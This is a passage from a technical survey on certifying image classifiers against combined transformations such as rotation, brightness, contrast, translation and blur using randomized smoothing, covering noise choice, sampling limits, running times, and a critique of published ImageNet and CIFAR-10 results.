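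The confidence limits must also hold at all grid points together. On a grid of 41 by 41 points, this raises the number of samples per point from 38,000 to about 75,000. The samples are pairs of numbers rather than images, so even millions of them take little compute. For a chain with two parameters, the defender could also integrate the known density with a method that returns guaranteed error limits, instead of sampling.

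Gaps in the grid are harder to account for. Missing a peak between grid points makes p too small, which makes ξ rise too steeply and the margin too large. In a test with contrast and brightness, coarser grids did produce higher values of ξ. They also produced higher values of V, which is the safe direction, and the differences in the margin shrank as the grid became finer. This is evidence for that chain, but it doesn't bound the error for other chains. The paper's formula for the integration error takes a maximum over all w from 0 to 1, which is infinite with Gaussian noise because p falls to zero at both ends. The defender can fix this by integrating only from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

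This problem appears to affect at least one published result. Oseledets and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 46% on ImageNet for brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction. With their noise levels of 0.4 for brightness and 30 pixels for translation, the normalized length at the corner of this range is 2.69, so the Gaussian rule requires a p_A above 0.996. They used 1,000 copies, and even a unanimous vote of that many supports a p_A of at most 0.993. Apart from padding effects, both parameters add when transformations are composed, so no valid rule based on p_A alone can improve on the Gaussian one.

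The 46% therefore cannot be a certified accuracy for the full rectangle. The misplaced distance factor would lower the required p_A to 0.91 and could explain the figure. An evaluation that left out the corners could also explain it.

### Where the method does not apply

The certificate requires a p_A above one half because the proof groups all other labels as wrong. A picture whose top label gets 45% of the vote and whose runner-up gets 10% receives no certificate, however stable the prediction is. Oseledets and colleagues found that this often happens when a chain combines translation with a wide range of contrast. They call the resulting classifiers "over smoothed", meaning that the noise is so strong that the correct label often fails to get half the vote. They also count a noisy copy as correct only if the base classifier gives the correct label a probability above one half.

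The chain also has to be resolvable, which excludes interpolated rotation and scaling. The original formulation adds a little pixel noise after the random transformation, which keeps the density smooth even for other chains. Oseledets and colleagues set this noise to zero in their experiments. They suggest that a positive amount could in principle extend the method to transformations that are not resolvable, but they have not worked out such a certificate. *GSmooth* (2022) handles changes such as zoom blur and pixelation by training a second neural network to imitate the transformation and proving a robustness bound for that surrogate. The guarantee for the real transformation therefore also depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

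## Choosing the noise, the training and the number of samples

A defender who has a certificate for the chain must still choose the width of the noise, how to train the base classifier to classify noisy images, and how many noisy copies to classify, all of which affect p_A.

### How wide to make the noise

Wider noise reduces the normalized length of an attack, so a lower p_A is enough to certify the classifier against it. Wider noise also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Li and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet by training and smoothing with three noise levels for each transformation.

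| Change and range | Noise levels | Certified accuracy | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 (pixel noise) | 9.8% / 30.4% / 20.0% | 55.6% / 46.2% / 32.2% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 (pixel noise) | 7.2% / 26.4% / 17.4% | 58.8% / 50.8% / 33.8% |
| Brightness, ±40% | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 70.2% / 70.0% / 67.6% | 73.2% / 72.2% / 69.4% |
| Contrast, ±40% | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 58.4% / 63.6% / 65.0% | 72.8% / 71.4% / 68.6% |
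| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 20 / 30 / 40 pixels | 0.0% / 50.0% / 55.4% | 70.0% / 72.6% / 70.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | mean of 5 / 10 / 20 | 0.0% / 51.6% / 48.4% | 63.4% / 59.2% / 53.2% |

For rotation, the lowest noise level gives the best benign accuracy but the worst certified accuracy. At a noise level of 0.25, the certificate covers only 18% of the images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, compared with 66% at 0.5 and 62% at 1.0. Raising the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore doesn't increase this share, and it reduces benign accuracy, so certified accuracy falls.

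The best pixel noise also depends on how tightly the defender has bounded the interpolation error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment on rotation with brightness, noise levels of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12 gave certified accuracies of 70.2%, 65.2% and 61.2% with the tightest bound, which used 2,000 fine points per gap. With 200 points, the same noise levels gave 42.0%, 59.2% and 60.4%, so the highest noise level became the best. A defender who can measure more distances should do that first and then lower the noise.

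### Dividing the margin among the links

In an additive chain with Gaussian noise, the certificate holds if the normalized length of the combined change is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A). The square of this length is the sum of the squares of the individual changes, each measured in standard deviations of its own noise. Suppose the attacker may change brightness by 0.2 and shift the picture by 20 pixels. With noise standard deviations of 0.2 and 20 pixels, each change contributes one standard deviation, so the length is 1.41 and p_A must exceed 0.921. Doubling the brightness noise lowers that requirement to 0.868. Doubling it again lowers the requirement only to 0.849, because translation now accounts for nearly all of the length. Doubling both noises from their original values would lower it to 0.760.

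Widening one link's noise by 1% reduces its squared contribution by about 2%, so widening helps most on the link with the largest contribution. The defender has to weigh this gain against the effect on the vote. At the best split, slightly widening any link's noise would lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by the same amount as it lowers the normalized length. Links whose noise does little harm to the classifier should therefore get wide noise and use up little of the margin.

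On ImageNet, brightness noise of 0.4 lowers benign accuracy by only 2.2 points, yet Li and colleagues use 0.2 when they combine brightness with rotation. Wider brightness noise might have let them certify more images under the combined change, but they do not report that test.

The blur noise in the chain of four changes is another candidate for an increase. In the earlier worked example, its mean was 5 and p_A had to exceed 0.9934. Raising the mean to 10 would lower that threshold to about 0.973, so certification would allow about four times as many wrong votes. For blur alone, the same increase lowered benign accuracy by 4.2 points.

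### Training the base classifier

An ordinary network does badly on heavily altered images, so Li and colleagues train the base classifier on random transformations. For resolvable chains, they usually draw these from the same noise they use for smoothing. For rotation, they draw angles uniformly from a slightly wider range than the one they certify (±35 degrees for a certificate of ±30) and add the pixel and brightness noise. They use the same training for rotation alone and for rotation with brightness.

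They also use consistency regularization, a penalty on networks whose predictions vary between noisy copies of the same picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write the penalty for pixel noise δ as

λ E[KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x + δ))] + η H(f̄(x)).

Here f(x + δ) is the network's list of label probabilities for one noisy copy, and f̄(x) is the average over copies. KL measures how far one copy's prediction is from the average. The entropy H is large when the average is spread over many labels. λ and η are weights. In a chain, the randomly transformed picture replaces x + δ.

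The penalty is useful because the margin grows quickly as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the margin from 2.33 to 3.09, although it changes the average accuracy on noisy copies by less than one point.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues train a 110-layer network from scratch for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). On ImageNet, they fine-tune an existing 50-layer network for two epochs. For rotation and scaling, they start from a network already trained to withstand pixel noise. Oseledets and colleagues also fine-tune for two epochs, using a consistency penalty. This takes 3 to 18 hours on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues did not tune their training settings and expect that better training would improve the results.

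The training noise and the smoothing noise can differ, since the proof holds for any base classifier. For brightness with contrast on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues train with noise of 0.4 and smooth with 0.6, because they found that wider smoothing noise helps with large ranges. For changes of ±40% in both brightness and contrast, the wider noise lowers the required p_A from 0.9988 to 0.986.

### Over-smoothing

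Oseledets and colleagues certify only 9% of ImageNet images against contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 combined with translations of up to 25 pixels in each direction. When they add brightness changes of up to 0.2 and reduce the translations to 15 pixels, they certify 6%. They attribute these weak results to over-smoothing, where noise keeps the correct label below half of the vote.

The range itself does not require an especially high p_A. With their noise of 0.4 for log contrast and 30 pixels for translation, the normalized length at the worst corner is 1.30, which requires a p_A of about 0.904. For contrast alone, with narrower noise and a wider range, they certify 68%.

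However, classifiers can sometimes handle contrast and translation noise. With the four-part chain of Li and colleagues, which includes contrast noise, 20 pixels of translation noise and blur, 32.8% of the pictures reach the very high p_A that the certificate requires. The chain behind the 6% result has the same contrast noise, but only 15 pixels of translation noise and no blur. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the gap, and so may the stricter way Oseledets and colleagues count correct copies.

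More samples cannot fix over-smoothing, because they only bring p_A closer to a true frequency that is too low. The defender can instead narrow the noise or improve the training. For additive chains, a separate estimate of the runner-up's share also helps. For example, if the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the Gaussian rule certifies a normalized length of up to 0.58, before any allowance for sampling error.

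### What a unanimous vote can certify

If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the Clopper–Pearson condition becomes (p_A)ⁿ = α, so p_A = α^(1/n). With p_B set to 1 − p_A, the method cannot certify any attack longer than Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however good the classifier is. The table uses an error level of α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | p_A after a unanimous vote | Largest normalized length |
|---|---|---|
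| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 |

This limit explains the jump for translation on ImageNet. Li and colleagues use 100,000 copies, which can certify a normalized length of at most 3.81. With noise of 20 pixels, a shift of 100 pixels has a normalized length of 5, so the certified accuracy had to be 0.0%, even though the benign accuracy was 70.0%. Noise of 30 pixels lowers the length to 3.33, which makes certification possible, but only if the classifier mislabels at most 23 copies. Noise of 40 pixels lowers the length to 2.5 and raises the number of tolerated errors to about 545.

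Certifying a length of 5 would take about 24 million noisy copies of the picture, all classified the same way. At the speed Li and colleagues report for translation, that is roughly 11 hours per picture. Wider noise would reach the same length with far less computation.

The limit is lower for chains that need the adjustment for changed noise width. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for contrast changes of ±40% was 0.0% with noise of 0.2 and 82.4% with noise of 0.3. At a contrast factor of 0.6, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies supports a length of only 2.12 after the adjustment. The attack's length is 2.55 with noise of 0.2, which exceeds this limit, and 1.70 with noise of 0.3, which is within it.

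The 0.0% for blur with a mean of 5 has a different cause. A unanimous vote could certify a squared radius of 44, above the required 36. But the certificate depends on the copies blurred by more than 36, and only about 75 of 100,000 are. The network rarely sees such heavy blur in training, so it probably misclassifies too many of them.

When the vote isn't close to unanimous, extra copies soon add little. If the true frequency is 90%, the true margin is 1.28. A typical vote of 1,000 copies supports a margin of about 1.11, a vote of 10,000 about 1.23, and a vote of 100,000 about 1.26.

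### Confidence over many grid points

A certificate for rotation relies on a vote at every grid point. If each of 556 votes had an independent error rate of 0.001, the chance of overestimating p_A at least once would be 43%. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error level by the number of grid points, which gives about 0.0000018 for each vote. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the correction lowers the largest certifiable length from 3.20 to 3.01. Nearly twice as many copies would restore the original limit.

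The effect of the correction grows slowly with the number of grid points. Even for a chain with both rotation and scaling, which has 309,136 grid points, the limit would be about 2.89.

To save time, Li and colleagues use progressive sampling. They classify the copies in batches and recalculate p_A after each batch. As soon as p_A is high enough, they move on to the next grid point. If it is still too low after about 10,000 copies, they stop and issue no certificate for the picture.

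Checking repeatedly raises the chance of error, because any check can pass on a lucky run of samples. With batches of 256 on CIFAR-10, a grid point can be checked up to 40 times, and the algorithm uses the same error level for every check, with no separate correction for the repetition.

The certificate is still sound at the stated level, because dividing by the number of grid points is stricter than necessary. If a picture should not be certified, the true frequency is too low at one or more grid points. A false certificate requires any such point to pass, regardless of the other points. With 40 checks at a level of 0.001/556, the probability of this is at most about 0.00007. The argument works whenever there are at least as many grid points as checks. A defender could instead divide 0.001 by 40, the number of checks, which would raise the largest certifiable length to 3.07.

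### Running times

Li and colleagues report the following average certification times per picture on one Tesla T4 graphics processor.

| Chain | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 s | 45 s |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 s | 326 s |
| Brightness, contrast, translation and blur | 43 s | 238 s |
| Scaling and brightness | 45 s | 1,402 s |
| Rotation (±30 degrees) and brightness | 157 s | 2,476 s |
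| The same, with an extra pixel perturbation | 520 s | 3,464 s |

At these speeds, certifying 500 ImageNet pictures for rotation with brightness takes about two weeks. A resolvable chain requires only one vote regardless of its length, but adding a change can still slow certification. Brightness with contrast takes about ten times as long as brightness alone on CIFAR-10 and seven times as long on ImageNet. The chain of four changes takes less time than brightness with contrast on both datasets.

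For chains with a grid, certification time depends on how close the votes are to the required level. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the tightest bound, a typical picture needs a p_A of 87%, and 95 unanimous copies are enough to show this at one grid point. If every point passes after its first batch, the total is about 142,000 copies instead of 5.6 million. With the looser bound, the requirement rises to 99.6%, which takes at least 3,300 copies per point, and the average certification time rose from 62 to 490 seconds. With only 56 grid points, the average fell to 6 seconds because most pictures failed early. The extra pixel perturbation in the table also raises the required vote, which slows certification.

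Oseledets and colleagues use 1,000 copies of each image and certify 500 ImageNet images against combined brightness and contrast changes in 1,350 seconds, or 2.7 seconds each. The time per copy is roughly the same as in Li and colleagues' work, though the hardware differs. The smaller sample limits the certifiable length to 2.46, or 2.43 with the slightly stricter confidence bound that Oseledets and colleagues use.

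### Newer ways to choose and remove noise

Three papers from 2025 improve smoothing against small pixel perturbations. Each addresses a choice that certifying chains also requires, though none presents its method as a certificate for chains.

**Noise chosen for each picture.** Some pictures tolerate more noise than others, but choosing the noise level separately for each picture can invalidate the certificate. The proof requires the same noise before and after the attack, and an attacker who alters the picture might also change which level is chosen. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To keep it constant, they choose the level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the error level is split equally between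 their votes.

On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per picture instead of 14.1. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method with variable noise. The advantage over fixed noise is less clear, because at every radius that Sun and colleagues report for ImageNet, one of the two fixed noise levels certified more pictures than variable noise did. With variable noise, a defender doesn't have to favor small or large radii, but this matters less if the defender has a single stated range to certify.

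For rotation, both votes would have to succeed at every grid point. The chosen noise level could differ between grid points, as long as it stayed constant in the region around each one.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025). Their guarantee divides the change in each pixel by that pixel's noise, as the normalized length does for the parameters of a chain. They report relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

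Their theorem also allows noise that is correlated between dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, the full correlation matrix would have more than 22 billion entries, so in practice they use independent noise. An additive chain has only a few parameters, so correlated noise would be easy to use there. It would help if the attacker's parameters tended to rise and fall together, but it would make a rectangular range harder to certify. For two parameters with a correlation of 0.5 and limits of one standard deviation each, the length at the worst corner rises from 1.41 to 2.

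**Removing the pixel noise.** Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a network that removes noise before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studies denoisers taken from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. If the true noise is sε and the denoiser estimates it as sε̂, the classifier receives x + s(ε − ε̂). The leftover error can make the picture unlike anything the classifier saw in training. This error grew with the noise level in a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for the noise that misleads the classifier most and train the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

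This approach could help most with rotation and scaling, where pixel noise causes much of the loss in benign accuracy. With pixel noise of 0.5 on ImageNet, a denoised classifier tested by Sun and colleagues labels 74.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 46.2% for the rotation classifier of Li and colleagues. The comparison favors denoising because the denoised classifier is much larger and did not have to learn rotated pictures. A denoiser trained on upright photographs may also handle black corners and random brightness shifts badly. Denoising does not apply to chains without pixel noise, such as brightness with contrast.

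Denoising also increases the computation needed for each copy. Classifying 10,000 denoised CIFAR-10 copies takes about 14 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics processor. A full vote at each of 556 grid points would take more than two hours per picture, although progressive sampling could reduce that to a few minutes when the votes are clear.

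## The certified accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In their 2021 experiments, Li and colleagues drew 500 test images at random from each dataset and used the same 500 for every chain. They set the error level at 0.001 per image. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image for chains without a grid, and up to 10,000 at each grid point for the others. The table gives certified accuracy, with benign accuracy in parentheses.

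| Chain and range | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±40% | 82.4% (86.8%) | 61.4% (72.2%) |
| Brightness, contrast, translation and blur | 58.2% (77.6%) | 32.8% (61.6%) |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% (82.6%) | 30.4% (46.2%) |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% (82.6%) | 26.8% (45.8%) |
| The same, with a pixel perturbation of L2 norm up to 0.05 | 55.2% (82.6%) | 26.6% (45.8%) |
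| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% (79.8%) | 26.4% (50.8%) |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 54.2% (79.6%) | 23.4% (50.8%) |
| The same, with a pixel perturbation of L2 norm up to 0.05 | 51.2% (79.6%) | 22.6% (50.8%) |

The chain of four changes has wider ranges on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, brightness and contrast vary by ±20%, the translation is up to 10 pixels and the squared blur radius is up to 10. On CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast vary by ±10%, the translation is up to 5 pixels and the squared blur radius is up to 1. Relative to image width, however, the maximum translation is larger on CIFAR-10, at about a sixth of the width compared with less than a twentieth on ImageNet.

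The undefended networks correctly label 88.6% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% of the ImageNet images. For rotation with brightness on ImageNet, smoothing lowers accuracy by 28.6 points to 45.8%, and certification fails on another 19.0% of the images. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowers accuracy by only 6.0 points, and certification fails on another 21.2% of the images. The pixel noise explains much of the difference, since its standard deviation is 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Better ImageNet results for rotation therefore depend mainly on a base classifier that stays accurate under heavy pixel noise.

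Adding a brightness change to rotation or scaling lowers certified accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points in the four cases where the largest brightness change equals one standard deviation of the brightness noise. With rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, where the largest brightness change is half a standard deviation, certified accuracy falls from 70.6% to 70.2%.

The drop in certified accuracy from the extra pixel perturbation also depends on the noise. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.05 equals one standard deviation of the pixel noise used for rotation, and it lowers certified accuracy by 6.2 points. The noise used for scaling has a larger standard deviation, 0.12, and the drop is 3.0 points. On ImageNet, the same perturbation is a tenth of a standard deviation. It lowers certified accuracy by 0.2 points for rotation, which is one image out of 500, and by 0.8 points for scaling.

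### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under the worst attack in the range is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack, because a better attack might change more labels.

Li and colleagues tried three attacks, each with 100 starting points per image, and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt produced a wrong label. The random attack draws parameters uniformly from the range. The second, Random+, draws them more often from near the ends of the range, where harmful changes are more likely. The third adapts projected gradient descent, a standard attack that raises the classifier's loss step by step. This version chooses its starting points as Random+ does, tries moving each parameter up or down by a tenth of its range, keeps the most damaging move, and repeats this ten times. The next table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks,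 for the same ranges as before.

| Chain | CIFAR-10, smoothed | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, smoothed | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | 85.8% | 9.6% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Brightness, contrast, translation and blur | 67.6% | 5.6% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation | 69.2% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation and brightness | 68.2% | 9.0% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Rotation, brightness and pixel perturbation | 64.0% | 0.4% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
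| Scaling | 67.0% | 51.2% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Scaling and brightness | 66.8% | 11.6% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Scaling, brightness and pixel perturbation | 61.8% | 2.6% | 35.6% | 4.8% |

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier is about as accurate as the undefended network under rotation alone and 13.4 points less accurate under scaling alone, because it starts with a much lower benign accuracy. When the attacker can also change the brightness, the undefended network's accuracy drops to 21.2% with rotation and 8.8% with scaling, while the smoothed classifier's accuracy hardly changes. Even the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, 26.8% with rotation and 23.4% with scaling, is higher than the undefended network's accuracy under these combined attacks.

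The comparison somewhat favors smoothing because Li and colleagues trained the base classifiers on altered images but the undefended networks only on clean ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the training data, and an ordinary network trained on rotated and brightened images would be a stronger baseline.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy on ImageNet is 7.0 points for contrast with brightness, 10.0 for rotation with brightness and 14.6 for the chain of four changes. Some images in the gap may have a harmful combination of changes that the attacks missed, while others are probably stable but fail the certificate. For the chain of four, part of the gap may come from the order of steps in the proof.

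Testing an undefended network with only a few attack attempts can badly overstate its robustness. Under contrast and brightness changes on ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy is 20.8% after ten random tries per image, 1.2% after a hundred, and 0% after a hundred tries with Random+. The smoothed classifier's accuracy falls only from 70.4% to 68.4% between ten and a hundred random tries.

### Beyond the certified range

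Li and colleagues also widened the ranges without retraining. When rotations on ImageNet go up to 45 degrees instead of 30, with brightness changes of ±20%, certified accuracy falls from 26.8% to 21.8% and attacked accuracy from 36.8% to 33.4%. When scaling goes up to ±50%, with brightness changes of ±30%, certified accuracy falls from 23.4% to 11.6% and attacked accuracy falls to 26.6%.

Widening the contrast range from ±40% to ±50%, with brightness still at ±40%, lowers certified accuracy from 61.4% to 45.0%, but accuracy under attack only from 68.4% to 67.6%. The classifier seems to handle the wider range almost as well, so most of the drop in certified accuracy comes from the stricter vote that the certificate requires.

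The contrast range behind the 45.0% is also unclear. At a contrast factor of 0.5 with noise of 0.4, the published condition allows a normalized length of at most 1.68, even if all 100,000 copies agree, but the corner of the range has a length of 2.00. Unless Li and colleagues used wider noise for this test, the 45.0% cannot cover contrast factors from 0.5 to 1.5. It could cover factors from 0.67 to 1.5, a range that is symmetric in the logarithm of the factor, like the one in their proof. If they used the same convention for ±40%, the 61.4% covers factors from 0.71 to 1.4 rather than 0.6 to 1.4.

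Li and colleagues tested their classifier for the chain of four on corruptions outside the chain, with mixed results. They used the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 19 kinds of corruption such as fog, frost and pixelation. They compared the classifier with AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10-C, the smoothed classifier averaged 67.4% accuracy, AugMix 65.6% and the undefended network 53.9%. On ImageNet-C, the smoothed classifier averaged 21.9%, AugMix 25.7% and the undefended network 18.3%.

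The averages combine very different results. On pixelated ImageNet pictures, the smoothed classifier reached 55.6% accuracy, compared with 19.6% for the undefended network. On severely brightened ones, it reached 35.8%, compared with 56.8% for the undefended network, although brightness is part of the certified chain. A user can therefore infer little about much larger brightness changes from a certificate for changes of ±20%.

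### The General Lipschitz results

Oseledets and colleagues presented General Lipschitz at the ECAI conference in October 2024. The table gives their ImageNet results and those they list for TSS.

| Chain | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS, as listed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | Factors 0.6 to 1.4; ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Gamma and contrast | Powers 0.8 to 1.4; factors 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% | – |
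| Brightness and translation | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast and translation | Factors 0.8 to 1.2; ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast, brightness and translation | Factors 0.8 to 1.2; ±0.2; ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Translation, blur, brightness and contrast | ±3 pixels; radius 1 to 3; ±0.1; factors 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% | – |

The only chain with a CIFAR-10 result is contrast with brightness, where General Lipschitz reaches 85.5% and TSS 83.4%.

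Oseledets and colleagues use a dash where a method does not certify the model for "the given distribution parameters", so the dashes do not show that TSS fails on those chains. For the chain of four, they draw the blur from a Rayleigh distribution, while the TSS condition assumes exponential blur noise, which may be why they left the entry blank. But the TSS condition covers contrast with translation under the noise they used, so they could have filled in that entry.

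Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of their ImageNet images for a chain of the same four changes, over a wider range in every parameter, so 20% is far from the best result anyone had reached. Their higher figure doesn't show that their bound is tighter, because they used a hundred times as many copies, different noise and a differently trained network.

### How to compare the two sets of results

General Lipschitz limits horizontal and vertical shifts separately, whereas TSS limits the total distance. A range of ±56 pixels in General Lipschitz is therefore a square whose corners are 79 pixels from the center. For translation alone, Oseledets and colleagues report certified accuracy on that square of 49% for General Lipschitz and 28% for TSS. Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0% with TSS for all shifts of up to 100 pixels, a disc that contains the whole square. The 28% therefore reflects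 the settings chosen for TSS in the later paper, which produced a much weaker result than the original settings.

For brightness with translation, 1,000 copies are too few to support the worst corner of the range. With noise of 0.4 and 30 pixels, that corner has a normalized length of 2.69, but 1,000 copies support only 2.43, so both entries in that row should be 0%. The 2% for TSS is ten images, which suggests that this column used more copies or a smaller range. The other entry, 46%, is a bigger problem, because no valid method can beat the Gaussian rule on this chain with the same votes.

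Differences in convention do not remove the conflict. If the total distance of the shifts were at most 56 pixels, the length would fall to 1.93 and 1,000 copies would be enough, but the two methods would still have to agree. If the 30 were a variance instead of a standard deviation, the length would be much greater. Oseledets and colleagues defend their small sample by reporting that more copies make a negligible difference unless the top-class probability is between 0.98 and 1, but the corner requires a probability of 0.996, which is within that range.

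The results for single changes help to explain the figure. The published algorithm misplaces a distance factor, which makes it underestimate the effect of an attack. The next table compares the p_A that the exact rule requires with the p_A that would be enough if the experiments had the same error. The competing method is TSS for brightness and translation, and the Rayleigh certificate of Muravev and Petiushko for gamma.

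| Change and range | General Lipschitz | Competing method | Exact rule | Misplaced factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 69% | 68% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Translation, ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Gamma, powers 1 to 2 | 66% | 54% | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Gamma, powers 0.5 to 1 | 66% | 61% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Brightness and translation | 46% | 2% | 0.996 | 0.91 |

In every row, General Lipschitz reports a higher figure than an existing exact rule gives. The gamma rows are the most informative. Under the exact rule, powers up to 2 are harder to certify than powers down to 0.5, and the competing method's results are correspondingly lower for them. With the misplaced factor, the two thresholds are almost equal, and General Lipschitz reports 66% for both.

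The misplaced factor is the most likely explanation, though differences between the trained networks could account for some of the gaps. An evaluation that skipped the corners of the range could explain the translation results but not the gamma results, because gamma has only one parameter and its range has no corners. Oseledets and colleagues also write that each figure is the lowest value anywhere on the plotted range. Running their public code on a single corner, with a known p_A, would settle the question.

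The other General Lipschitz figures need the same caution. The three-point lead for contrast with brightness is plausible, because a numerical method can do better than the two-step TSS proof, but the misplaced factor could also have produced it. That factor may also have made the 9%, 6% and 20% figures too high.

The 62% for gamma with contrast is hard to check. Oseledets and colleagues list noise of 0.1 for the logarithm of contrast, so doubling the contrast is a change of 6.9 standard deviations. If the chain applies contrast before gamma, 1,000 copies are too few to certify a change that large. If gamma comes first, the random gamma power also scales the attacker's contrast change, and whether the change can be certified depends on the exact gamma noise. They write this noise as "Rayleigh(0, 0.1)", although the standard Rayleigh distribution has only one parameter.

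The 2021 ImageNet figures are still the safest to use for combined contrast and brightness changes and for the chain of four transformations. Both papers use 50-layer networks on ImageNet, so their results are better evidence about the certificates than about what a current network could achieve with them.

### Certificates and security

A model may be less secure than its certified accuracy suggests, even if that figure is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure, and that calling it a guarantee can encourage users to neglect other protections, a risk they call "security theater".

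They mainly argue that a certified label may be wrong and that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75, so every input gets a certificate but none of the certificates is useful.

Certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories. Computing it requires the true labels, which are known in a laboratory but not in a running system, so a running system can't tell which certified labels are correct. For rotation with brightness on ImageNet, 26.8% of the test images are certified with the correct label, but an operator would also see an unknown number of images certified with the wrong one.

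For some chains of transformations, an operator can use a certificate to rule out that an attack changed the label. These chains are exceptions to Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that the only reliable information for an operator is the absence of a certificate. Suppose the attacker can change the brightness by at most 20%, and the system certifies the image it receives for ±20%. Undoing the attack is itself a brightness change within that range, so the original image must have the same label. The operator still doesn't know whether that label is right or whether anyone altered the image. This reasoning fails for blur, because the certificate covers only added blur and the original is sharper than the received image. It also fails for interpolated rotation, because rotating the image back does not restore the original.

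A second argument is that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows an image's certified distance knows where not to search, and Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which this knowledge improved attacks. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The danger is probably smaller for the certificates in this section, which give a yes or no for one fixed range, than for certificates that give a separate distance for each image.

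They also object that certificates cover too few kinds of attack. An attacker needs only one change that works, and certificates for small pixel perturbations usually don't cover geometric changes. Certificates for chains do cover them within stated ranges, but the general problem remains, as the low accuracy on severe ImageNet-C corruptions shows.

Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They accept this, but reply that a false sense of security may do more harm than the protection does good. The second is that researchers write for technical readers, who understand the limits. They reply that the people who deploy or pay for a system often do not, so researchers should plainly state the threat model and the limits of each certificate. They do not measure how users interpret certificates, so the claim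 about false confidence remains a plausible prediction. The argument that a certificate cannot show that the label is correct does not depend on such measurements, because it follows from the definition of a certificate.

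## Choosing between smoothing, deterministic verifiers and bounds for random changes

The certificates described so far apply to a smoothed classifier. They hold against an attacker who chooses the transformation parameters, but have a small, known chance of being wrong. Deterministic verifiers prove robustness for an ordinary network without sampling error, but so far only for small images and mostly for narrow parameter ranges. Bounds for random changes also apply to an ordinary network, and give an upper limit on how often its label changes when the parameters are random rather than chosen by an attacker.

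### How DeepG encloses the transformed images

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced a verifier called DeepG. It handles any composition of rotation, translation, scaling and shearing (slanting the picture), followed by a contrast and brightness change. This sequence interpolates only once, after combining all the geometric changes. The proof doesn't cover a system that rotates a picture, stores it and then scales it, because that system interpolates twice.

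DeepG splits the parameter range into pieces. For each pixel in each piece, it computes one linear function of the parameters that stays below the pixel's value and one that stays above it. To get the lower function, it samples parameters and finds the linear function that lies below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. This function may still rise above the true value between samples, so DeepG calculates an upper limit on that error, using a bound on how fast the pixel's value can change, and lowers the function by that amount.

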